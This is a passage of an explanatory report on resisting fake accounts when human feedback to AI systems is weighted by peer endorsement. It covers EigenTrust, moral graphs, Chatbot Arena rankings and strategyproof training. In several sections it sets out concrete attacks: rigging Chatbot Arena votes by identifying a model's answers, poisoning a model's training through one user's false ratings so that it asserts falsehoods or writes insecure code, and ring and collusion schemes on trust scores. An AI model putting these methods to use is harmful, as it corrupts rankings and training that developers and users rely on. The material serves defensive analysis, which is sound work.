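# Sybil resistance when human feedback is weighted by peer endorsement

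## What is feedback weighted by peer endorsement?

Feedback weighted by peer endorsement is a way of pooling human judgments in which the participants determine how much each person's judgment counts. Members of a website or rating project vouch for one another, and a program uses these endorsements to calculate a voting weight for each account. The weight determines how much the account's ratings or votes count. Designers have proposed such schemes for ranking posts, moderating forums and shortlisting grant applicants, and some proposals for training AI systems use closely related mathematics. These schemes don't need a central authority to choose experts, but one person can open many accounts and have them vouch for each other.

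### From votes to rankings and trained models

Human feedback here means people's ratings, comparisons or votes, used to train, rank or steer an AI system or a ranking algorithm. The simplest way to use it is to count it, as a forum does when it sorts posts by their total upvotes.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the most common way to train a language model on human feedback, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, usually paid labellers, compare or rank several of the model's outputs. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts a score for any output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high scores. The reward model usually assumes that a person prefers output x to output y with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))), where r(x)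 and r(y) are the outputs' scores. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, using a sum with one term for each comparison. A voting weight multiplies that term, so a comparison from an account with weight 0.3 counts three times as much as one from an account with weight 0.1.

Without weights, every account's vote counts equally. Suppose ten people compare two answers and split seven to three. If one of the three opens five more accounts and votes the same way with each, the result flips to eight to seven. In the tally, the extra accounts look like five more voters, and in reward model training, they add five more terms to the training objective. Giving each person an equal vote is fair, but a computer counts accounts, and the number of accounts matches the number of people only while opening a second account is more trouble than it's worth.

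### Douceur's result

In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation secretly controls many fake accounts to gain influence meant for many separate people. Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper on peer-to-peer computer networks. Douceur claims that without a central authority to check identities, a large system can rule out such attacks only under assumptions that no real system meets.

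In this argument, entities are the actual machines or people, and identities are the names under which they appear. Participants see only a newcomer's messages. If no trusted agency certifies which entity is behind each identity, participants can test newcomers themselves or rely on endorsements from identities they have already accepted.

A test has to be something that one entity could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of data. It must also be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pose as ρ participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, the attacker can finish one, free the computer and take the next under a new name, without limit.

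Vouching does worse. Suppose an identity is accepted once q accepted identities vouch for it. A group of attackers that holds q accepted identities can then use them to vouch for as many new ones as it likes. It can get those q identities by having q members or by having the resources to pass the entry test often enough. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a single attacker with minimal resources can get multiple identities accepted by showing a different one to each batch of q testers. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 50, the attacker can get 20 identities.

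To rule all this out, every participant would need nearly the same resources, everyone would have to test all identities simultaneously, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur holds that in a large system these conditions can neither be justifiably assumed nor achieved in practice, even though the model favors the defender by assuming that messages always arrive and nobody can jam the network. The paper concerns computers, but its reasoning also applies to human raters wherever the entry test measures something that software can now do, because ρ is then large.

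Many systems that seem to have no authority actually rely on one. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines by their internet addresses and so relied on the body that allocates them. His result is about keeping fake accounts out. It doesn't cover how much influence they gain once they are in, and this limit matters for the systems built since.

### The EigenTrust formula

Under a rule of q vouchers, an accepted fake account vouches as strongly as anyone else. Endorsement weighting instead gives a person's endorsements more weight when other people endorse that person strongly. Each person's weight therefore depends on other people's weights, so the rule is applied repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used a similar circular definition in a 2014 essay on "eigenmorality", in which people earn moral credit by cooperating with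 others, and earn more when those others have more credit.

The standard version comes from file-sharing. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, published in 2003, wanted users to avoid peers who served fake or damaged files. Each peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives a local score s_ij. The algorithm sets negative scores to zero and divides by the total:

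c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

Each peer's endorsements now add up to 1, so nobody can create trust by handing out enormous scores. The price is some lost information, since a stranger and a peer with a bad record both get zero. If C is the table of all these shares, the vector t of final scores solves

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

For each account, the term Cᵀt (the superscript means that rows and columns are swapped) adds up the endorsements that the account receives, each multiplied by the endorser's score. The vector p spreads a total of 1 over the seed accounts, which the operators trust from the start, and a is the restart probability. An account's score is the share of time that an imaginary walker spends there. At each step, the walker jumps back to a seed with probability a and otherwise follows an endorsement to another account. From an account that endorses nobody, the walker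 always goes to a seed.

Take four accounts with Ada as the only seed and a = 0.2. Ada endorses Ben and Cleo equally. Ben endorses only Cleo, Cleo endorses Ada and Dan equally, and Dan endorses only Ada. The formula becomes four equations:

- Ada = 0.8 × (½ Cleo + Dan) + 0.2
- Ben = 0.8 × ½ Ada
- Cleo = 0.8 × (½ Ada + Ben)
- Dan = 0.8 × ½ Cleo

Substitution gives Ben = 0.4 Ada, Cleo = 0.72 Ada and Dan = 0.288 Ada. Putting these into the first line yields Ada = 0.5184 Ada + 0.2, so Ada's score is 0.2/0.4816, or about 0.415. A computer reaches the same values by repetition, starting with all the trust on the seed:

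| Account | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.488 | 0.415 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.144 | 0.166 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.208 | 0.299 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.120 |

Ben and Dan each have one endorser, who gives them half of an endorsement. Ben still scores higher than Dan because Ben's endorser, Ada, scores higher than Dan's endorser, Cleo. If Ada and Dan prefer one answer and Ben and Cleo prefer another, an equal vote ends in a tie, but Ada and Dan's answer wins the weighted vote by 0.535 to 0.465.

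Most of the defense comes from the seeds. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of peers served only bad files and vouched for one another. About 87% of downloads were bad when users picked sources at random, and about 10% when they picked by EigenTrust score. The researchers report that without seeds, the same mutual vouching greatly raised the attackers' scores. They also warn that no seed may belong to the attackers' group, and suggest using very few seeds, such as the network's designers. In Douceur's terms, this brings back a little central authority, because somebody has to vouch for the first few accounts, though not for the others.

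### One score for everyone, or one for each viewer

EigenTrust produces a global score, so Ada's score is 0.415 no matter who looks it up. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, also produces global scores, and EigenTrust's picture of a walker draws on it. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) describes PageRank's scores as identical from every perspective and adds that the original version has no defence of its own against fake accounts.

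Changing p changes the scores. If all four accounts serve equally as seeds, Ada and Cleo tie at 0.321 and Ben and Dan at 0.179. If Ben is the only seed, Cleo scores 0.332, Ben 0.296, Ada 0.239 and Dan 0.133. These are Ben's personal scores, and each other viewer's personal scores are calculated the same way, with that viewer as the only seed. Kamvar and colleagues allow a milder form, in which a peer combines the global scores with its own direct experience and so avoids a partner who has treated it badly but everyone else well.

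The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, uses a cruder global scheme. Upvotes add to a member's karma, and more karma makes the member's own votes count for more. One member reported that their strong vote was worth six points, while one from somebody with between 10 and 100 karma was worth two. Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare videos, also uses vouches between contributors. EigenBench applies EigenTrust to language models that judge one another.

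EigenKarma, a prototype that volunteers built in 2023, calculates karma separately for each user, so accounts have no overall total. Upvoting a post adds its author to the voter's trust graph, and some of that trust passes on to the people the author trusts. Visitors to a profile see only the karma given by their own network, so even a million upvotes from accounts outside it make no difference to them. The designers meant EigenKarma as a component for other tools. For example, a forum could spread trust outward from its core team, and a grant-maker could start from researchers in one field to see which applicants scored well. Users reached it through a website and a Discord bot, and a few communities tried it. A later commenter who had hoped to improve it called it "basically abandoned".

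Personal scores work where each reader sees their own feed. A shared ranking, or a model that everyone uses, needs a single set of weights, so somebody has to decide whose viewpoint to base them on.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues applied this mathematics to values. They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They asked each person what a chatbot should consider when it answers one of three contentious questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4, a language model, interviewed each participant and wrote up the answer as a "values card", which lists what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. GPT-4 also wrote stories in which somebody moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the character had become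 wiser. If a majority agreed that the character had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

PageRank then picked the winning values for each context. Unlike a plain count, it lets judgments build on each other. If some participants find A wiser than B, and others find D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D. "Informed Autonomy" was the value that came up most often in interviews with women who had had or considered an abortion. As more judgments came in, it climbed to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly by direct votes. The researchers read this as expertise rising without anyone naming the experts in advance, though this reading is tentative because it rests on one value in one scenario.

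Developers would turn the graph into a training signal by finding the context of a conversation, looking up the top value for it, and having people or a language model rate how well each output fits that value's card. The 2024 paper left that step for later. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the process as a way to filter out ideological slogans and find a group's wisest values with graph algorithms.

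The arrows in a moral graph join values, and no participant earns standing from them. A fake account therefore cannot become highly trusted, but it can still affect the result because every participant's judgment about an arrow counts the same. Five hundred people with three stories each give at most 1,500 judgments, an average of no more than fifteen for each of the 100 arrows, so a handful of duplicate participants could decide some of them. PageRank would then pass the error along to every value further up the chain. The case study recruited its participants through Prolific, a commercial recruitment service, and relied on that company to supply distinct people. An open version would need some other protection. Klingefjord and colleagues claim robustness only against well-meaning participants who repeat slogans, and leave hackers and malicious actors to future work.

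### Are trusted people good judges of trust?

Every endorsement score for people depends on an assumption that Kamvar and colleagues state for file sharing, that a peer who shares genuine files will probably also rate other peers truthfully. The moral graph depends on a similar assumption about values: if one value is wiser than a second, and the second is wiser than a third, then the first is wiser than the third. Its designers found support for this over one step and called for more research.

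For people, the assumption fails most clearly when someone deliberately violates it. In another simulation by Kamvar and colleagues, some attackers earned trust by serving only good files, then used it to endorse partners who served bad ones. With 500 good uploads, the group caused around 5,000 bad downloads, about twice as many as when each attacker mixed good and bad files for the same effort. The endorsers' scores never fell because they served no bad files themselves. The network still did better than one without scores.

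Honest people can be poor judges too. In *Six degrees of separation*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, neilbrown (2025) points out that people trust one friend about food, another about music and a third about character, and that at most one of those kinds of trust could pass along a chain. One reader of the EigenKarma proposal objected that an upvote doesn't distinguish between these kinds of trust, since a person with bad judgment sometimes writes a good post. *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper on cryptography, describes a related danger, which is that if A trusts B, B can in effect add to the list of things A takes on trust.

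In *The transitivity of trust*, Katja Grace points out that if friends failed each other 1% of the time and trust simply multiplied, a friend's friend would fail you about 2% of the time, yet people act as though the risk were much higher. Grace suggests that friends behave well towards each other because they expect to meet again. People have mostly seen how their friends treat them, so even a sincere recommendation overstates how a friend will treat a stranger. The restart probability allows for this only roughly, because at a = 0.2 each further step keeps 80% of the trust however well the person passing it on judges character.

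Whole groups can also err together. *Eigendemocracy* (2014), a post on the community site MetaFilter, quotes Aaronson as expecting that millions of people would rate Conservapedia, a conservative encyclopedia, above Wikipedia, and would rate those who agreed with them as trustworthy. This would create a second network of experts, nearly separate from the first and just as internally consistent. Aaronson replied that anyone could see the separation. But seeing it does not settle which network's feedback should get more weight. In a seeded score, that choice depends largely on where the operators place the seeds.

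## How few false votes can change a result?

Endorsement weights are worth adding only if an unweighted system is easy to manipulate. Much of the evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote and counts every vote equally. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. Developers advertise high rankings, so they and their supporters have a motive to cheat.

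### Two attacks on Chatbot Arena

Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how well this works. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a target model's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

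They then simulated an attacker who votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise abstains. The simulation used the site's past votes, so it didn't affect the real ranking.

| Move in the simulated ranking | Genuine votes the model already had | False votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

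The attacker submits about 65 prompts for each false vote because any one model rarely comes up. The false votes make up between 3% and 16% of the target model's votes, which is a more useful comparison than their tiny share of the 1.7 million votes in the dataset.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other 64 prompts. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position slightly, for example by lowering a rival just above it. The researchers replayed about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and added false ones. They report that hundreds of added votes can improve a model's rank. With 20,000, targets rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own battles. In one test, the target rose five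 or six places without appearing in any of the new battles. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

### What the defences do

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* also puts a price on an attack. If the attacker needs N actions and the site allows m per account, then

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the classifier

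where ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. Without defences, one account is enough, and the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, the move from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. Most defences work by raising one of these prices.

The researchers told the site's operators about the problem in August 2024. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and the operators began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. At the time, they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

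Statistical checks helped less. The researchers compared each user's votes with the usual pattern, which exposed attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include their target. Attackers who followed the public ranking in those battles looked like ordinary users. The site could catch them by publishing slightly wrong scores, but then everyone would see a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record. Their strongest attacks still moved the target up six or seven places, and a filter like this also removes honest votes that contradict the record. A rich attacker could also hire many real people to vote, which the Google-led team considers almost impossible to prevent.

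The platform, now called Arena, has grown to more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, as Arena (2026) reports. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear affect the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like. Under Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking. Arena also makes the ranking code public and promises to release some of the data, so outsiders can check the calculations.

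The April policy lists no measures against fake accounts. An older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised statistical defences and optional logins. The public rules therefore don't show how strong the current protection is. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles, after correcting for a bias towards the left-hand answer and another towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. This may help, because more honest votes dilute false ones. But every new model starts with no votes, and a few hundred false ones are a large share of its first 1,000.

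### Close scores without an attacker

A ranking can depend on a handful of votes even if nobody cheats. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined an older public set of 57,477 Arena votes. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, replaced the top model with another version of GPT-4. The new top model had lost both of those votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

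These two defeats mattered so much because surprising results have more influence under the Bradley–Terry formula. Each vote pulls a model's score by the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the model's predicted probability of winning. If that probability is 95%, a win pulls the score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one surprising defeat offsets about 19 expected wins. If the two leading models are almost tied, removing two such defeats can reverse their order.

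The top models' scores are so close that the data hardly show which is better, so the finding is more informative about first place than about the models' quality. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and two votes picked at random would almost never have this effect. In a basketball dataset, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team. The leader was much harder to change on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It took the removal of 92 of 3,355 human judgments, or 2.7%. The researchers credit the questions and the judges, although MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

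A defence has to keep an attacker's influence smaller than the margin that decides the result. Some margins are only a couple of votes, so no fixed number of false votes is safe.

### False ratings in training

Ratings also affect the models themselves. Arena's *How It Works* says the site shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers, and chatbot companies collect upvotes and downvotes from their own users.

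Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what one ordinary user could do with such ratings. The user could write prompts and rate the replies, but not edit them or access the training system. In the attack, the user got the model to produce a false answer some of the time, then rewarded that answer and penalised the true one. The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr, a small open model. Afterwards, Zephyr chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check could easily miss the damage.

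The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. For the fake news, 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. As on Arena, the total amount of honest feedback can be a misleading guide to safety, because only feedback on the same question counts, and there is none about an invented animal.

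The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts and news disappeared from its open-ended answers in most tests, but they appeared in 16% of answers when half of 10,000 ratings were false. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 false ratings. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new falsehood. With a second training method, the reported effects fell to 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The experiments used small open models, and commercial developers may filter their feedback in ways that outsiders can't test.

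A limit on ratings per account would make this harder for a user with one account, but with a limit of ten, a user would need only 20 fake accounts to submit the same 200 ratings.

### Exaggeration and strategyproof training

People can also distort training by exaggerating what they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how a system combines their answers have a reason to answer strategically. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about politeness. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, while answer B scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A totals ½ + ½ = 1 and B totals ¾ + 0 = ¾, so a system that adds their values chooses A.

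Now the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like accuracy. Their reported value for A falls to ½ − ½ = 0, and B wins by ¾ to ½. The first rater gains ¼ and the second loses ½. These numbers come from a proof in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which shows that in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained system almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody actually cares about.

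A training method is strategyproof if honest answers are each rater's best choice whatever the others do. In the worst case, any strategyproof method gives a group of k raters at most 1/k of the benefit that the best system would. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that any rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, so it can ignore what nearly everyone wants.

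Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method first estimates how much each rater values each quality, such as accuracy or politeness, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then takes the median across raters for each quality and chooses the system that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain.

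The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions. Each rater's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known qualities, and the system must be able to adjust every quality independently. The example above breaks the second assumption, because neither answer combines B's accuracy with A's politeness. Real answers involve similar trade-offs, such as between detail and length. The guarantee also covers only what each rater can gain alone, so it doesn't cover a person who controls several accounts.

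### Why a median still needs good weights

One extreme score can move the mean much more than the median. If five people score an answer 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, the mean is 5.4 and the median, the middle score, is 5. If the last person changes 7 to 100, the mean jumps to 24 but the median stays at 5. A ten-point scale would limit the mean to 6 in this example, but scores in a reward model usually have no maximum.

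Fake accounts, however, can move the median. If the fifth person opens two more accounts and scores 100 with each, the list becomes 4, 5, 5, 6, 100, 100, 100, and the median rises to 6, which is still no higher than the highest honest score. With five accounts against four honest people, the median is 100. An attacker who controls a majority of the accounts can choose any result.

Far fewer fake accounts are needed when a group is divided. Suppose four honest people score an answer 0 and three score it 10, which gives a median of 0. If an attacker adds two fake accounts that score it 10, the median moves to 10, even though the attacker controls only two of the nine accounts (22%). A median limits the effect of extreme scores, but it can still change sharply when opinion is almost evenly split, just as a few votes can reorder two nearly tied models on a leaderboard.

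Voting weights can help in both cases. To find a weighted median, the system lists the scores in order and adds up the accounts' weights until it reaches half the total. Take the four honest people again, with scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6, against five fake accounts that all give 100. If each honest person has a weight of 0.2 and the fake accounts share the remaining 0.2, the median is 5. If the fake accounts have vouched for one another until they hold 0.6, the median is 100. Robust averaging therefore depends on a rule for assigning weights that keeps the attacker's share small.

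## How do attackers raise their endorsement scores?

An attacker's share of an endorsement score depends on where the random walk restarts and on how much trust honest people give to accounts the attacker controls. The attacker can raise that share just by opening accounts if the walk can restart anywhere, but has to get trust from honest people if it restarts only at honest seeds.

### Nine thousand fakes beside a thousand people

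An example network has 1,000 honest accounts and 9,000 fakes, and the fakes endorse only one another. Its scores come from the EigenTrust formula, in which a walker follows endorsements and jumps back to a starting account with probability a.

Suppose that the walker can restart at any account, with equal chances. Nine restarts in ten land on a fake, and the walker then stays among the fakes until the next restart, because none of them endorses an outsider. If no honest account endorses a fake, the fakes' total score S satisfies

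S = (1 − a)S + 0.9a

which gives S = 0.9. Any honest endorsement of a fake adds to this, so the fakes hold at least 90% of the total score. The attacker hasn't had to persuade anyone. With 99,000 fakes, the share would be at least 99%.

Now let the walker restart only at honest seeds. Trust can then reach the fakes only through an attack edge, which is an endorsement from an honest account to an account the attacker controls. If an honest account with score x gives the fakes a share w of its endorsement, the equation becomes

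S = (1 − a)(S + wx)

Inside the brackets, S is the trust that the fakes pass among themselves and wx is the trust that arrives from outside. The factor 1 − a removes what the restarts send back to the seeds. Solving for S gives

S = (1 − a)wx/a

With a = 0.2, w = 0.1 and x = 0.05, S is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05/0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. The number of fakes doesn't appear in the formula, so nine million fakes would share the same 2%. The walker enters the group on 0.4% of its steps and stays for five steps on average, because each step has a one-in-five chance of ending the visit.

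*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of restart in a simulated network of AI agents that do jobs for one another. When a group of bad agents vouched for its own members, the attack succeeded 3.9% of the time with restarts at honest seeds and 23.0% with restarts anywhere. Restarting anywhere was therefore worse than picking agents at random without scores, which let the attack succeed 14.1% of the time.

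### What an attack edge is worth

If several honest accounts endorse fakes, their contributions add up. Let W be the average share of endorsement that honest accounts give to the fakes, with high-scoring accounts counting for more. The honest accounts hold 1 − S in total, so

S/(1 − S) = (1 − a)W/a

At a = 0.2, the attacker gets about 17% of all voting weight if honest accounts give 5% of their endorsement to the fake accounts, and half if they give 25%.

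An endorsement's value is proportional to wx, so it rises with the endorser's score and falls as they endorse more accounts. If someone who has endorsed one person endorses a fake account equally, the fake gets half of their trust, but it would get only 1% from someone with the same score who already endorses 99 people. An inactive member who once earned a high score can therefore be a more valuable target than a busy one.

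Dividing each person's ratings by their total removes information about how many positive ratings they gave. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) gives the example of a buyer who has rated 1,000 deals with each of several sellers. If Bob has one positive rating, Charlie has nine and the rest are neutral, Bob gets 10% of the buyer's trust and Charlie gets 90%. They get the same shares if Bob has 100 positive ratings and Charlie has 900. A few positive ratings can therefore carry as much trust as many, as long as the person giving them has praised nobody else.

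Seeds are the most valuable targets. If there is only one seed, its score is at least a, so a tenth of its endorsement is worth at least 8% of all voting weight when a = 0.2. *A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems* (2019) reports a test with a restart probability of 0.1 in which the number of fakes that passed as honest jumped after the fifth attack edge, the first to connect directly to the seed. The number stayed roughly constant at the other restart probabilities tested.

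Raising the restart probability weakens every attack edge. With w and x unchanged, the 2% in the example would be 4.5% at a = 0.1 and 0.5% at a = 0.5. But frequent restarts keep trust close to the seeds, so honest newcomers a few endorsements away would have little voting weight. At a = 1, only the seeds would have any.

### Rings, chains and stars

Once some trust has reached the fake accounts, the attacker gains by keeping it among them. In the example, the fakes hold 2% of the trust because they endorse only one another. They would hold about 0.7% if they gave half of their endorsements to outsiders, and 0.4% if they endorsed only outsiders. They would also hold 0.4% if they endorsed nobody, because EigenTrust then sends the walker back to the seeds.

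Two accounts are enough to get the whole 2%. Suppose the honest endorsement goes to one fake account, and that account and a second fake endorse each other. The first then scores 1.1% and the second 0.9%. Alone, the first would have scored 0.4%, so a partner that nobody else endorses nearly triples its score. *MeritRank* (2022) describes heavily weighted rings of this kind as the most effective attack on PageRank scores, because the walker keeps passing through the same accounts.

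In a chain, each fake account endorses only the next one. The scores are 0.4%, 0.32%, 0.256% and so on, and ten accounts together hold about 1.8%, slightly less than in a ring. But some scores count only whether a walk reaches an account before restarting, not how often. A second trip round a ring then adds nothing to the score, while a chain still works because, as *MeritRank* points out, every account along it gets a positive score.

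In a star attack, many new accounts endorse one leader. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe this attack on the original PageRank, which relies on new accounts having some score to pass on. In the network with 9,000 fakes and restarts allowed at any account, a leader that exchanged endorsements with all the other fakes would hold 40% of the total score. If restarts happen only at honest seeds, followers that receive no trust can't pass any to the leader.

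### Rules that count accounts

The 2% limit protects a vote only if each account's voting weight is proportional to its score. If a site instead gives one full vote to every account with a score above zero, the attacker can spread the 2% thinly over 9,000 fake accounts, which again cast 90% of the votes.

Milder rules have the same weakness. A designer might weight each account by the square root of its score, so that the most trusted members don't dominate. Splitting a score among many accounts then increases its total weight. If 1,000 honest accounts share 98% of the score equally and 9,000 fakes share the other 2%, the honest weights add up to about 31.3 and the fake ones to about 13.4, which gives the fakes 30% of the vote.

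Two rules in the file-sharing system of Kamvar and colleagues depended on the number of accounts. New peers start with a score of zero, so the system gave them a chance by picking a zero-score peer for 10% of downloads. If nearly all the zero-score peers are fakes, they get nearly all of those downloads, and real newcomers rarely get to prove themselves. The system also had several peers calculate each score and settled disagreements by majority vote. The researchers acknowledge that a group with more than 40% of the network could influence the scores this way. They consider such a group unlikely unless one attacker creates thousands of identities, and suggest making it harder to join the network to prevent that.

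### Collusion and bought endorsements

Real people can use the same methods without fake accounts. In the four-person network from the first section, Cleo and Dan together held 42% of the voting weight. If they agree to endorse only each other, their combined share rises to 72%. Cleo rises to 0.4 and Dan to 0.32, while Ada falls to 0.2, her minimum as the only seed, and Ben falls to 0.08.

The formula for S gives the same result. Ada gives half of her endorsement to Cleo, and Ben gives all of his, so S = 4 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.08) = 0.72. Nobody lied about who they were, so a check that each account belongs to a different person would find nothing wrong. The pattern doesn't prove bad faith, since two specialists who sincerely admire each other's work would also produce it.

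Buying endorsements requires less coordination. In the worked example, an attacker who paid a member with 5% of the score for a tenth of their endorsement would gain 2% of all voting weight. The seller loses little, because a score depends on the endorsements an account receives. Their score falls only by the trust that would have flowed back through the people they stop supporting. The other accounts the seller endorsed lose the most, because their shares shrink to make room for the buyer. The formula cannot detect payment, so any penalty has to rely on evidence from outside the network.

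### Good behaviour before fraud

The attacks described so far depend on who endorses whom. Attackers can also earn trust with good work and then misuse it, as some did in the earlier file-sharing simulation. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of this in a simulated market where 100 people bought from and rated one another. Thirty-two accounts were trusted from the start, and ten belonged to attackers. The attackers behaved normally for the first 50 of 100 rounds because buyers in such markets usually avoid sellers with no history.

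| What the attackers did after round 50 | What happened to their average EigenTrust score |
|---|---|
| Each sold bad goods and gave unfair ratings alone | Fell towards zero |
| The same, while praising one another | Rose sharply, then fell |
| Praised one another but sold good products half the time | Rose and stayed high |
| Split into sellers of bad goods and "spies" who sold good ones but rated unfairly | Rose and stayed high |
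| Mixed good and bad sales with fair and unfair ratings | Rose, then swung up and down |
| Used spies who sometimes rated fairly | Rose, then swung up and down |

EigenTrust worked only against the two simplest frauds. In the others, satisfied customers kept giving the attackers trust, which the attackers passed among themselves. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a site could look for the score swings in the last two rows, since ordinary users' scores don't normally swing that way. This would miss the attackers in the middle rows, whose scores stayed high.

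A high score can also bring more chances to earn trust. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers who always downloaded from the most trusted source. In each run, a different peer was on its way to supplying almost every file it could. So if scores decide whose work people see, an early lead can grow by itself, however someone gets it. Choosing sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, largely removed the effect.

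Attackers can also be honest only when little is at stake. Simone and colleagues describe sellers who build a reputation on small deals and cheat on large ones. They recommend taking the size of each deal into account, but ratings of AI answers have no price attached. A contributor could judge hundreds of routine comparisons honestly, lie about the few that decide which company's model comes first, and still have an almost entirely accurate record.

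### Carrying trust into another subject

An attacker can also earn trust in a field where that is easy and then exploit it in another. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 100 simulated agents worked in five fields. The attackers did good work in code generation and praised one another there, then moved to security review and did bad work. Other attackers helped transfer the reputation to security review or joined that field under new identities. Each request had eight candidates, and the researchers compared four ways of choosing among them over 30 runs.

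| How the network chose an agent | Attack success | Attackers' profit per unit invested |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.8% | 3.35 |
| One EigenTrust score for all fields | 37.6% | 6.52 |
| A separate EigenTrust score for each field | 21.6% | 3.32 |
| MG-EigenTrust, with verified evidence and penalties | 2.9% | −0.80 |

Even with five honest seeds, ordinary EigenTrust did much worse than random choice because it recommended the attackers for work they had never done well. Using separate scores fixed this but was barely better than random choice.

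MG-EigenTrust keeps a score for each field and lets some trust pass between related ones. It also requires agents to put down a deposit, which it destroys or freezes when there is proof of fraud. These penalties provided nearly all the protection. Without them, the attack succeeded 33.3% of the time, while removing the adjustment for how closely two fields are related made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues note that the two fields in the test were similar, so the test may have understated the adjustment's value.

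The 2.9% figure applies only if every piece of bad work in the second field produces proof. When only a quarter did, the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time and still made a small profit. The system caught 95% of attackers, but its false-positive rate was 55%, which on the usual definition means it wrongly flagged more than half of the honest agents. The researchers say it would need better thresholds, appeals and human oversight before real use. Proof is also much easier to get for broken code than for ratings, because someone who prefers the less accurate of two essays might be lying or might just like how it reads.

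Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, show how little borrowed trust an attacker may need. They studied a score that estimates an agent's ability at one skill partly from its record at a related one:

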